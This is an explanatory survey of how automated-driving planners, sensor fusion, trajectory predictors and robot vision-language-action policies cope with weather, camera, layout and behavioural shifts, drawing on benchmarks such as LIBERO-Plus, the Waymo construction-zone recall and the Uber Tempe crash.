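In real recordings, the scene usually changes along with the weather. Wang, Zhou and colleagues addressed this in *The Constant Eye* (February 2026) with a benchmark called navdream. They used an image generator to repaint the three forward-facing camera views of 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dawn, dusk, dust, motion blur and the look of an old photograph. The road layout, the traffic and the human driver's recorded path stay almost exactly the same, so any drop in a planner's score should come from the change in appearance.

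The score runs from 0 to 100. It multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way and running red lights by a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. The team tested three end-to-end planners on five of the styles:

| Planner | Original images | Repainted images | Repainted, with frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
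| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 87.2 |

These averages understate the danger. The share of scenes in which LTF's planned path left the drivable area rose from 7.6% to 12.5%.

The last column shows the team's remedy, a frozen image encoder like those that helped Mallak and Maalouf's policies. They replaced each planner's own encoder with DINOv3, a successor to DINO, and trained only the rest of the planner on ordinary driving data. The planners then scored less than one point lower on the repainted images than on the originals. The original LTF, trained instead on the other five repainted styles, still lost 3.3 points. With a smaller DINOv3, LTF lost 1.9 points on the repainted images when the encoder was frozen, but 6.5 when the encoder kept training on the driving data, plausibly because further training ties it to textures that happen to be useful in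 one dataset.

Even so, navdream tests only half of the weather problem. The repainting has to keep the scene recognisable, while real snow can hide a car completely. None of the ten styles is fog or full night, and repainting a road wet does not make it slippery. The underlying scenes are also fairly easy. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that the best planners already score above 90 on them under an earlier version of the metric, and that they don't test whether a car can recover once it has drifted off course. (A later section asks how well artificial weather predicts results in the real kind.)

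### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla relies on cameras for automated driving, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors reduce safety because their readings can conflict with those from the cameras, and the software must then resolve the conflict. Extra sensors also cost money and need calibration and cleaning. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes multi-sensor perception as a major source of complexity in automated vehicles, and *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that adding sensor types does not always improve performance.

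There is evidence that conflicting sensor data harms performance. In Bijelic and colleagues' tests in dense fog, simple fusion of all sensors scored 74.1, while the camera alone scored 87.9. The network had learned from clear-weather data, in which the sensors agree, so bad lidar data lowered its score.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) found a more extreme case in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*. Three standard detectors that combine cameras and lidar scored between 67 and 69 mAP with both sensors working. Without lidar data, all three scored zero, although every camera still worked. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes.

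When a system fuses sensor data, a water drop on a lens can affect the combined picture well beyond the pixels it covers. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* that common fusion methods weight data by its content, without checking whether the sensor was working properly in that part of the view. Their method estimates reliability separately for each small region, so the planner can ignore the drop and keep the rest of the image.

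But these failures come from how engineers combine the sensors, which they can change. Zhang and colleagues gave the detectors a camera pathway that works without lidar, then withheld the lidar data in a quarter of training examples and the camera images in another quarter. In the worst case, a total loss of lidar, the detectors now scored between 32.8 and 34.7, about the same as the camera-only detector. Without cameras, they scored between 63.6 and 65.7. Their scores with both sensors working also rose slightly. The gap between detection with and without lidar was measured on one dataset and one family of detectors, and larger camera models may be better at judging distance.

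Bijelic and colleagues' adaptive fusion, which gives more weight to whichever sensor carries more information in each part of the scene, also removed most of the harm. On the cars that were hardest to detect, it beat the camera alone by 12 points in clear weather and 11 in snow or rain, but by less than 2 in dense fog. The system also had a near-infrared camera with its own flash, so the gains can't be attributed to lidar and radar alone.

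The argument for several sensors rests on independent failures. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object once in 10,000. Weather breaks that assumption. Suppose fog covers 1% of driving, and each sensor misses half of all objects in fog and 0.5% otherwise. Each still misses about 1 in 100 overall, but both now miss the same object about once in 400, nearly always in fog:

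0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

Adding a sensor that fog does not affect is therefore more useful than adding another that fog impairs. If a radar missed 1 object in 10 regardless of weather, adding it would reduce joint misses to about 1 in 4,000, even though the radar is far less accurate than the camera in clear air. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* argues more generally that engineers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

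So far, measured gains from radar are smaller than this reasoning suggests. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a camera and lidar detector, its score rose by about one point, with the smallest gain in the densest fog. Their simulated radar faced forwards and covered only 43% of the vehicles. It also did not record how strongly each object reflected the radar signal, which many radar methods depend on.

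This evidence suggests that conflict between sensors is a reason to train fusion systems to handle sensor failure, but only a weak reason to leave sensors out. Cost is a stronger reason, though none of these studies compares crash rates for otherwise identical cars with and without lidar. In nine K-Radar sequences, nothing is visible in the camera image, so a better vision model wouldn't help. A camera-only car in such conditions has to detect that it can't see, then slow down or stop. That ability to detect lost visibility is at issue in the federal investigation of Tesla covered later. Extra sensors don't remove every weather hazard either. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and the company still had to issue a recall over flooded roads.

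## New objects, positions and camera angles

A robot arm usually learns a task from recordings in which a person guides it. Suppose that in every recording a mug stands within 2 cm of the same spot, and the gripper can catch a mug up to 3 cm off centre. A policy that locates the mug and reaches for it will succeed in all of these scenes, but so will a policy that ignores the mug and reaches for the spot. Testing on more scenes like these can't distinguish the two policies, but if someone moves the mug 20 cm, only the policy that locates the mug will still work.

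The spot is a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developer wanted the model to learn. An object's usual angle or background can also be a shortcut.

Image classifiers were the first systems found to fail on objects in unfamiliar positions. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects in many poses. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. That year, Barbu and colleagues also released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects that people had placed at odd angles and in unusual spots in their own homes. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

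Larger and more varied training sets have since closed much of that gap. CLIP, an image encoder that Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, scored 72% on ObjectNet, compared with 33% for an older network that was equally accurate on ImageNet. Many robot policies now build on such encoders. These policies are much better at recognising a mug on its side, but they still have to convert what they recognise into movement.

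### Seven changes to a simulated scene

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks on which many vision-language-action models (VLAs) score above 95%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes in seven ways and tested ten models without retraining them. The last column gives the average fall in success rate over the ten models, in percentage points.

| Change | What it involves | Average drop |
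|---|---|---|
| Camera | Moving or turning the camera that views the whole scene | 62 |
| Starting pose | Altering the arm's joint angles at the start | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Blurring or distorting the images, or adding fog | 40 |
| Object layout | Adding objects or moving the target | 30 |
| Lighting | Altering colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | Rewording, often at greater length or indirectly | 25 |
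| Background | New textures for walls, floors and tables | 23 |

The models were OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST, Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. The next table gives success rates in percent for six of them.

| Model | Original | Camera | Start pose | Noise | Layout | Light | Instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
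| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Moving the camera or starting from a new pose changes the geometry of the task. If every demonstration starts from the same pose, a policy can succeed by repeating nearly the same path each time, but that path misses the object when the starting pose is different.

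Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest are large. The camera can move to twice its usual distance or swing around the scene by tens of degrees. Their published benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks is also harder than a random sample would be, because they removed many tasks that all or most of the models they tested could solve.

### What a small drop can hide

A policy can score as well after a change as before it, either because it still recognises the scene or because it never used the part of the input that changed. Several further tests in *LIBERO-Plus* distinguish between these explanations.

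Fei and colleagues distinguish between adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, lost little performance when extra objects appeared, but much more when the target moved. The researchers conclude that these models had learned where the target usually is rather than what it is. The result could also occur if the models recognised the moved object but couldn't produce the new movement.

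A test on a real robot arm favours the second explanation, at least for some models. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back 5 cm. They then swapped the objects, for example by telling the policies to rotate the banana. π0.5 and OTTER usually went to the banana but moved it back instead. Each run earned one point for the right object, one for the right action and one for completing the task. Over four such pairs, π0.5 scored 38% and OTTER 31%, close to the 33% earned by choosing the right object alone. Both had scored above 93% on the combinations in their training data. The two policies had tied each movement to its object, a shortcut that better object recognition would not remove.

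To study lighting, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was blacked out, but when only the main camera was, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials by using the camera on the robot's wrist. The wrist camera is close to the object, so a change in room lighting alters its image less. Under new lighting, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell 11 points with a wrist camera and 27 without one, so part of its apparent robustness to lighting comes from the wrist camera's position.

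The clearest result was that OpenVLA-OFT seemed to make little use of its instructions. Rewording them lowered its success rate by only 16 points, and in the group of LIBERO tasks that vary the object, deleting them altogether left success largely unchanged. When the team replaced the target, for example asking for tomato sauce where the original task asked for alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still picked up the original object. In training, the scene alone had been enough to identify the task.

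Models don't all ignore instructions to the same degree. OpenVLA lost 50 points when the wording of the instructions changed, which couldn't happen if it ignored them. On long, multi-step tasks, even OpenVLA-OFT did much worse without instructions.

### Changes in combination

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each condition. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change independently removed a fixed share of successes, then

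s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀.

The team measures the gap as a covariance, which is negative exactly when s₁₁ is below this value. In the table's averages, OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7% after a camera change and 76.7% with sensor noise, so the rule predicts about 47% with both. The measured gaps were consistently negative, so pairs of changes did more damage than predicted. Mallak and Maalouf's driving policies did not show this regular pattern. Moving them to the city at night lowered their performance slightly less than either change alone.

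### What retraining recovered

The team then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

The difference comes from how the team made the data. They replayed the original recorded movements in altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. Replaying can show a familiar movement from a new angle but can't produce a new movement, so the data contained no new starting poses or moved targets. The training cameras were also only 5° away from the test cameras, so the 92.8% is good evidence that a model can fill small gaps between known viewpoints, but weak evidence about how it would perform with a camera far from them.

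*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found that simply mixing in training data from other cameras raised a policy's success rate under camera changes from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered it from 91.1% to 78.7% with the ordinary camera. The paper's own method shows the model the same moment from two viewpoints and trains it to give the same action for both. That policy succeeded 87.2% of the time under camera changes and did no worse with the ordinary camera.

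### Results from 2026

Newer models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus overall, but their weak points differ. The figures for the first three models below come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a policy that also learns to predict future video. The last row shows w²VLA, Tsagkas and colleagues' own model.

| Model | Original | Camera | Start pose | Layout | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
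| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 96.9 | 94.6 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 88.2 | 96.0 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 87.0 | 87.5 |

w²VLA lost less than 2 points under new lighting or backgrounds and 79 under camera changes. It marks the target's position on a grid laid over the camera image, then learns which arm movement goes with each position on the grid. When the camera moves, the same grid position corresponds to a different place on the table. For this test, the simulator also supplied the true outline of each object, because some of LIBERO's objects don't look like what their names describe. The model therefore knew exactly where the target was in the image and still reached for the wrong place.

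Rewording the instructions did not reduce w²VLA's performance, because a separate planner translated each new wording into the same short command before the policy received it.

Other designs also help with only some changes. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives a policy a structured demonstration of the task as extra input. Its success rate was 23.5 points higher than a similar model's under camera changes but only 0.1 points higher under layout changes, because the objects were no longer where the demonstration showed them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents a method that makes policies less sensitive to visual changes, but reworded instructions and new starting poses still cause failures. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model succeeded in 63%, then 46%, then 29% of trials as the camera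 moved further from its usual place, but adding more distracting objects did not lower its score.

*E0.5* (2026) may report the best result so far without training on altered scenes. Its policy, which builds on a model of 3D geometry, scored 88.8% overall, with 98.5% under new lighting, 84.4% under camera changes and 83.7% from new starting poses. Changes in camera angle and starting pose remain harder than changes in lighting, but the best models no longer typically collapse as models did in 2025.

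Small differences between these scores mean little. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of π0 that scored 61.0% under camera changes and 40.8% from new starting poses, whereas Fei and colleagues had reported 13.8% and 6.0% on the same benchmark. *ΔWAM* does not explain the difference, so π0's well-known collapse may be partly due to one trained copy or one test set-up. Training on the test conditions can also inflate scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excludes one published model from its comparison because the model's developers had trained it on LIBERO-Plus itself.

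### Policies that allow for the camera's position

Most VLAs output movements relative to the robot's base, but their images show the scene relative to the camera, so moving the camera changes which movement matches a given image. If the camera swings 15° around the robot and the policy still acts as if it were in its old position, a 20 cm reach will end about 5 cm from its target. That is enough to miss a cup unless later images let the policy correct itself.

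Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, deal with this by splitting the problem in two. Their model, CamVLA, predicts a movement Δp_camera as seen from the camera, and separately estimates the rotation R between camera and robot. It then computes the movement to carry out:

Δp_robot = R · Δp_camera

The team tested it on a real arm with five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. They trained the policies on images from five cameras, then rotated three of the cameras around the robot. The table gives average success rates in percent.

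| Policy | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

CamVLA helped at every angle, but its lead over π0 was 16 points before the camera moved and 13 points at 15°, so it improved performance in general more than it protected against camera movement. One reason is that its error in estimating the rotation grew from 2.5° to 9.4°. Better estimates would solve only part of the problem. In simulation, when the training viewpoints were far apart, success stayed low even with the true camera position, so the unfamiliar look of the scene also lowers success. The tests excluded wrist cameras, which would have made the task easier.

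Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *One View, One Action*, keep the usual output but add a training task, in which the model also predicts each movement from the viewpoint of every camera. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised success over π0.5 from 66.2% to 75.4% under camera changes and from 67.2% to 88.4% from new starting poses. On a real arm, it doubled success under similar spatial changes, from 28.3% to 58.3% over three tasks. (Their π0.5 scores are about ten points below those in *ΔWAM*, another sign of how much results vary between teams.)

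### Real robots and unfamiliar homes

In simulation, Li and colleagues found that the performance of π0 trained with a single camera fell from 65.3% to 6.3% after the camera turned 15°. Performance dropped similarly on a real arm, even after training with five cameras.

Simulation and real tests agree less on the effects of light and background. *ΔWAM* also describes tests in which a robot with human-like hands moved cooking ingredients. With π0.5 in control, the robot's average progress was 0.73 out of 1 in the standard setting, 0.53 under red light, 0.10 under green light, and 0.10 with a new tabletop. In simulation, such changes had lowered the same model's score by almost nothing. Each real score averages only three trials, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the results are a reason to doubt that the problem of changing light and background is solved.

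Extra objects can also hurt performance more on a real robot. When Tsagkas and colleagues put three to five extra objects on the table, w²VLA's score on familiar tasks fell by 17%. The robot still aimed for the right object, but sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air.

These tests all used prepared tables. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, had mobile robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Performance improved as the company trained on more locations. With about 100 training locations, performance was close to that of a model trained on data from the test locations themselves.

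That is a much better result than the simulated tests of 2025 would suggest, probably because the LIBERO models were trained with one camera position and a narrow range of scenes, while π0.5 was trained in many different rooms. A new home changes the objects, light, layout and viewpoint at once, so a failure there doesn't show which change caused it. Simulation can isolate each change over thousands of trials, but its scores depend on how well it reproduces real light, friction and contact.

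### Closed ramps and construction zones

Familiar positions can also mislead a car. A freeway ramp that is closed for roadworks is where it has always been, and only signs, cones or barriers show that cars should not use it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled the automated driving system in 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. (Simulated tests with unfamiliar obstacles come up in a later section.)

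In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, after freeway driving had resumed, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

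CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributes the incidents to a failure to recognise closures and construction zones. The filing supports that for Phoenix. For the Bay Area, it lists two possible causes, either or both of which may apply: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car might have detected every cone and still driven between them, and more training images of cones would not have helped.

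Waymo sent NHTSA the first version of the report on 17 June and an amended one on 2 July. In both, it left the field for a description of the cause blank and didn't mention training data, so the filing doesn't establish that distribution shift caused the events. Roadworks that are rare in the data, or laid out in unfamiliar ways, could plausibly explain the missed signs, but so could a fault in the system's rules or maps.

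The remedy addresses both possible causes. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction zones and allowed more remote assistance for cars that enter them, so safety no longer depends only on the car recognising the signs. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

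## People who behave unlike the people in the data

Unlike a traffic cone, a pedestrian may move in the next three seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs time to slow down, so its planner must account for where other road users are going as well as where they are. Trajectory prediction estimates where they will go, but it relies on assumptions about how people normally behave, and those assumptions can fail even on a familiar road in clear weather.

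### From a tracked history to a planned path

The perception module detects each road user many times a second and links the detections into a track, a record of past positions, speeds and headings. The predictor takes the last few seconds of every nearby track, together with a map of the lanes and crossings. In simplified notation, it computes

p(Y | X, M),

where X stands for the tracks so far, M for the map, and Y for the road users' positions over the next few seconds.

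A motion predictor outputs a probability distribution because the same past movement can lead to several futures. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who reaches a T-junction without indicating. Averaging the left and right turns would give a path straight ahead, where there is no road. Predictors therefore usually output several separate paths, often six, each weighted by how likely it is.

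The planner then checks its own plans against these paths. Suppose a person is walking towards the kerb, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.95 to the person stopping there and 0.05 to them walking on into the road. A planner that considers only the most likely path will keep its speed. A planner that weighs each path by its probability and the harm it could cause will slow down, because a 5% chance of hitting someone matters more than a short delay. Neither planner can allow for a path that the predictor left out.

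A system that predicts people's movements relies on assumptions about normal behaviour to choose which paths to consider and how much weight to give each. Engineers can write these assumptions in as rules, such as that a vehicle will follow its lane, or a model can learn them from training data. If nearly everyone who reached a kerb in the recordings waited there, the model will give little weight to a pedestrian stepping out, and it may have too few examples to learn which signs come before it.

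Most research on this problem concerns cars. Wang and colleagues explain that driving has large shared datasets and a consistent task, while homes and factories differ so much in layout, robots and human behaviour that data from one site are hard to reuse at another.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

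The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, but the place and conditions were otherwise familiar. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, the road was dry and lit, and the company allowed testing at night.

Uber's system assigned each detected object to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and predicted its path from its tracking history and the usual goal of that class. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the earlier history. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as static. It gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified the woman as one.

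| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Travelling along the left lane or static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
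| 1.5 | Other | Static and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds and system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Operator starts to steer |

Each time the system relabelled the woman, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving across the road. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it still assumed she was heading the wrong way, because it had labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, and these normally travel along a lane.

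The delay used up the time the car needed to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. At the recorded speed, stopping within those limits would have taken roughly 42 metres, ignoring any processing delay. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency.

Even then, the system held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

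The rules about goals, tracking history and braking were design assumptions, and more training data would not have changed them. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's class changes, and applies the maximum allowed braking even when that can only reduce the force of a collision.

The changing labels look more like a learned error. The classifier's training data may have included few examples of a person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side at night, but this is a guess. The safety board attributed even the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking.

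The board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the design or the labels as the probable cause. The operator had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

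The National Transportation Safety Board listed several factors that contributed to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

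Volvo's automatic emergency braking, a simpler safeguard that came with the car, might have prevented her death, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The Tempe crash shows how an assumption about normal conduct can keep a system from recognizing a person its sensors have already detected. Missing training data doesn't explain the crash, but training can build the same assumption into a learned predictor without anyone writing it down.

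### New cities and new datasets

Malinin and colleagues tested learned predictors on places missing from their training data. They used 600,000 ten-second scenes that the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had recorded in six locations. The models predicted the last five seconds of each scene from the first five. The training scenes came from Moscow and had no rain or snow. The final test compared the models' performance on similar Moscow scenes with their performance on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, which could include rain or snow.

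The table gives final displacement errors in metres for two types of model, BC and DIM, each an ensemble of five networks. The minimum error is the lowest error among up to five predicted paths, and the weighted error is the average over all of them, using the weights the model assigns to each path.

| Model | Minimum error, Moscow | Minimum error, new cities | Weighted error, Moscow | Weighted error, new cities |
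|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1.64 | 2.28 | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| DIM | 1.49 | 2.00 | 3.26 | 4.09 |

The errors rose by between 26% and 39%. This doesn't isolate human behaviour, since road layouts and weather changed too.

The choice of measure also reverses the ranking of the models. DIM has the lower minimum error and BC the lower weighted error, probably because DIM's paths are more spread out, so one of them is more likely to be close. A planner can't know in advance which path will turn out best, so the weighted error better reflects the information it has to work with. (The models' uncertainty scores also distinguished new cities from Moscow hardly better than chance. Later detectors, such as the one in *Forecasting the Past* (2026), belong to the section on uncertainty.)

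In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025), Yao, Goehring and Reichardt tested whether more data would help a model generalise. They trained each predictor on one of two public datasets, Argoverse 2 or the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and tested it on both. To make the datasets comparable, they had every model predict the next 4.1 seconds of one road user's movement from five seconds of history, and removed map details that only one dataset had. This left about 200,000 training examples from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo.

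They expected models trained on the larger Waymo set to generalise better, but the results appeared to show the opposite. Their small model, EP-Q, represents paths as smooth polynomial curves. When it was trained on Argoverse 2, its average error with a single predicted path was 2% lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. When it was trained on Waymo, its error was 78% higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo.

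These percentages compare two test sets of different difficulty. The comparison changes if the test set stays the same:

| EP-Q trained on | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
| Waymo | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

The shift between Waymo and Argoverse 2 hurt performance in both directions. The model trained on Waymo did 26% worse on Argoverse 2 than the one trained on Argoverse 2, and the model trained on Argoverse 2 did 39% worse on Waymo than the one trained on Waymo. By this comparison, Waymo, the larger dataset, transferred slightly better, at least for EP-Q.

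Yao and colleagues also suspect that the two datasets differ in difficulty. Waymo normally provides 1.1 seconds of history, and extending this to five seconds may have moved many of the difficult turns and stops into the history that the model sees. Another possible reason is that Waymo's tracks contain less noise, so models trained on them perform worse on the noisier Argoverse 2 tracks. The researchers leave the question open.

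Comparisons between models need similar caution. The final error of QCNet, a much larger predictor than EP-Q, rose by 74% from Waymo to Argoverse 2, while EP-Q's rose by 49%, counting the best of six paths. QCNet's percentage rise was larger mainly because its error on Waymo was lower; on Argoverse 2 the two models' errors were almost the same, at 1.21 metres for QCNet and 1.20 for EP-Q. The team also had to limit the number of road users and map elements that QCNet processed, because it ran out of memory.

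### Three shifts within one dataset

Two datasets differ in many ways at once, so Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, controlled the difference by dividing about 45,000 scenes from a single dataset, Waymo, in several ways. Each division sets aside 15% of the scenes, chosen because they are extreme in one respect, and the models train only on scenes from the rest. The tests covered four established predictors and a simple one, called Naive, whose only input is the past movement of the recording car.

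The table gives the average change between familiar validation scenes and the test scenes. The displacement error is the final error of the best of six predicted paths. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 cm of another road user's recorded path, so it doesn't count actual crashes.

| Division | Test scenes | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
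| Uniform | Chosen at random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | Many irrelevant road users, then removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | Road users whose movements matter most to the recording car's safety | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | Unusual layouts, mostly long straight roads | +13.0% | −5.4% |

In BackgroundAgents, the predictions became less accurate, but the collision rate fell by more than a fifth because of how Navarro and colleagues built the test. Human annotators had marked which road users affected the recording car's behaviour. The team set aside the scenes with the most unmarked road users for testing, and removed those road users. A good prediction for the recording car should hardly change when, say, a parked car on the far side of a junction disappears.

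A scene could contain up to about 500 of these background road users, but only about 50 relevant ones. Removing the background left far fewer road users for a predicted path to hit. According to the paper, the collision rate fell because predictions rarely collide with the road users who remain. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the models became safer. AutoBot, one of the five models, had a higher collision rate even though the scenes were emptier.

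Removing the background road users can explain only part of the 21 to 27% rise in displacement error for four of the five models. The fifth, Naive, takes no input about other road users, so removing them doesn't affect it, yet its error rose by 12%. The test scenes must therefore have been harder in some other way. Comparing the same scenes with and without the background road users would separate the two effects.

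Displacement error can also understate the danger of a shift, because it counts a one-metre error along an empty lane the same as a one-metre error into the path of a cyclist. EgoSafeShift was the mildest of the three shifts by displacement error, but it was the only one in which the average collision rate rose.

Collision rate can't replace distance error, though. On the randomly chosen test scenes, Naive missed the final position by 10.7 metres on average and had a collision rate of 4.6%. Wayformer, the most accurate model, missed by 2.3 metres and had a collision rate of 6.1%. A developer needs both measures, and has to check that the number of road users is comparable before interpreting a change in collision rate. Closed-loop tests, which the next section covers, can show whether a bad prediction leads to bad driving.

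### When people adapt to automated cars

Deploying automated cars can also change how people behave. Suppose drivers learn that a robotaxi always gives way, and start pulling out in front of it when they would have waited for a human driver. A predictor that ignores which car is automated then faces concept shift, because the same positions and speeds now lead to different movements.

The best evidence from ordinary traffic comes from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They searched 25,906 scenes in the Waymo dataset for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space in front of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Among cases with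 similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

The most dangerous cut-ins did not become more common. Gaps under 5 metres made up 9.1% of cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 14.4% of those in front of human drivers. The cars cutting in were also typically driving about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was usually widening as they entered.

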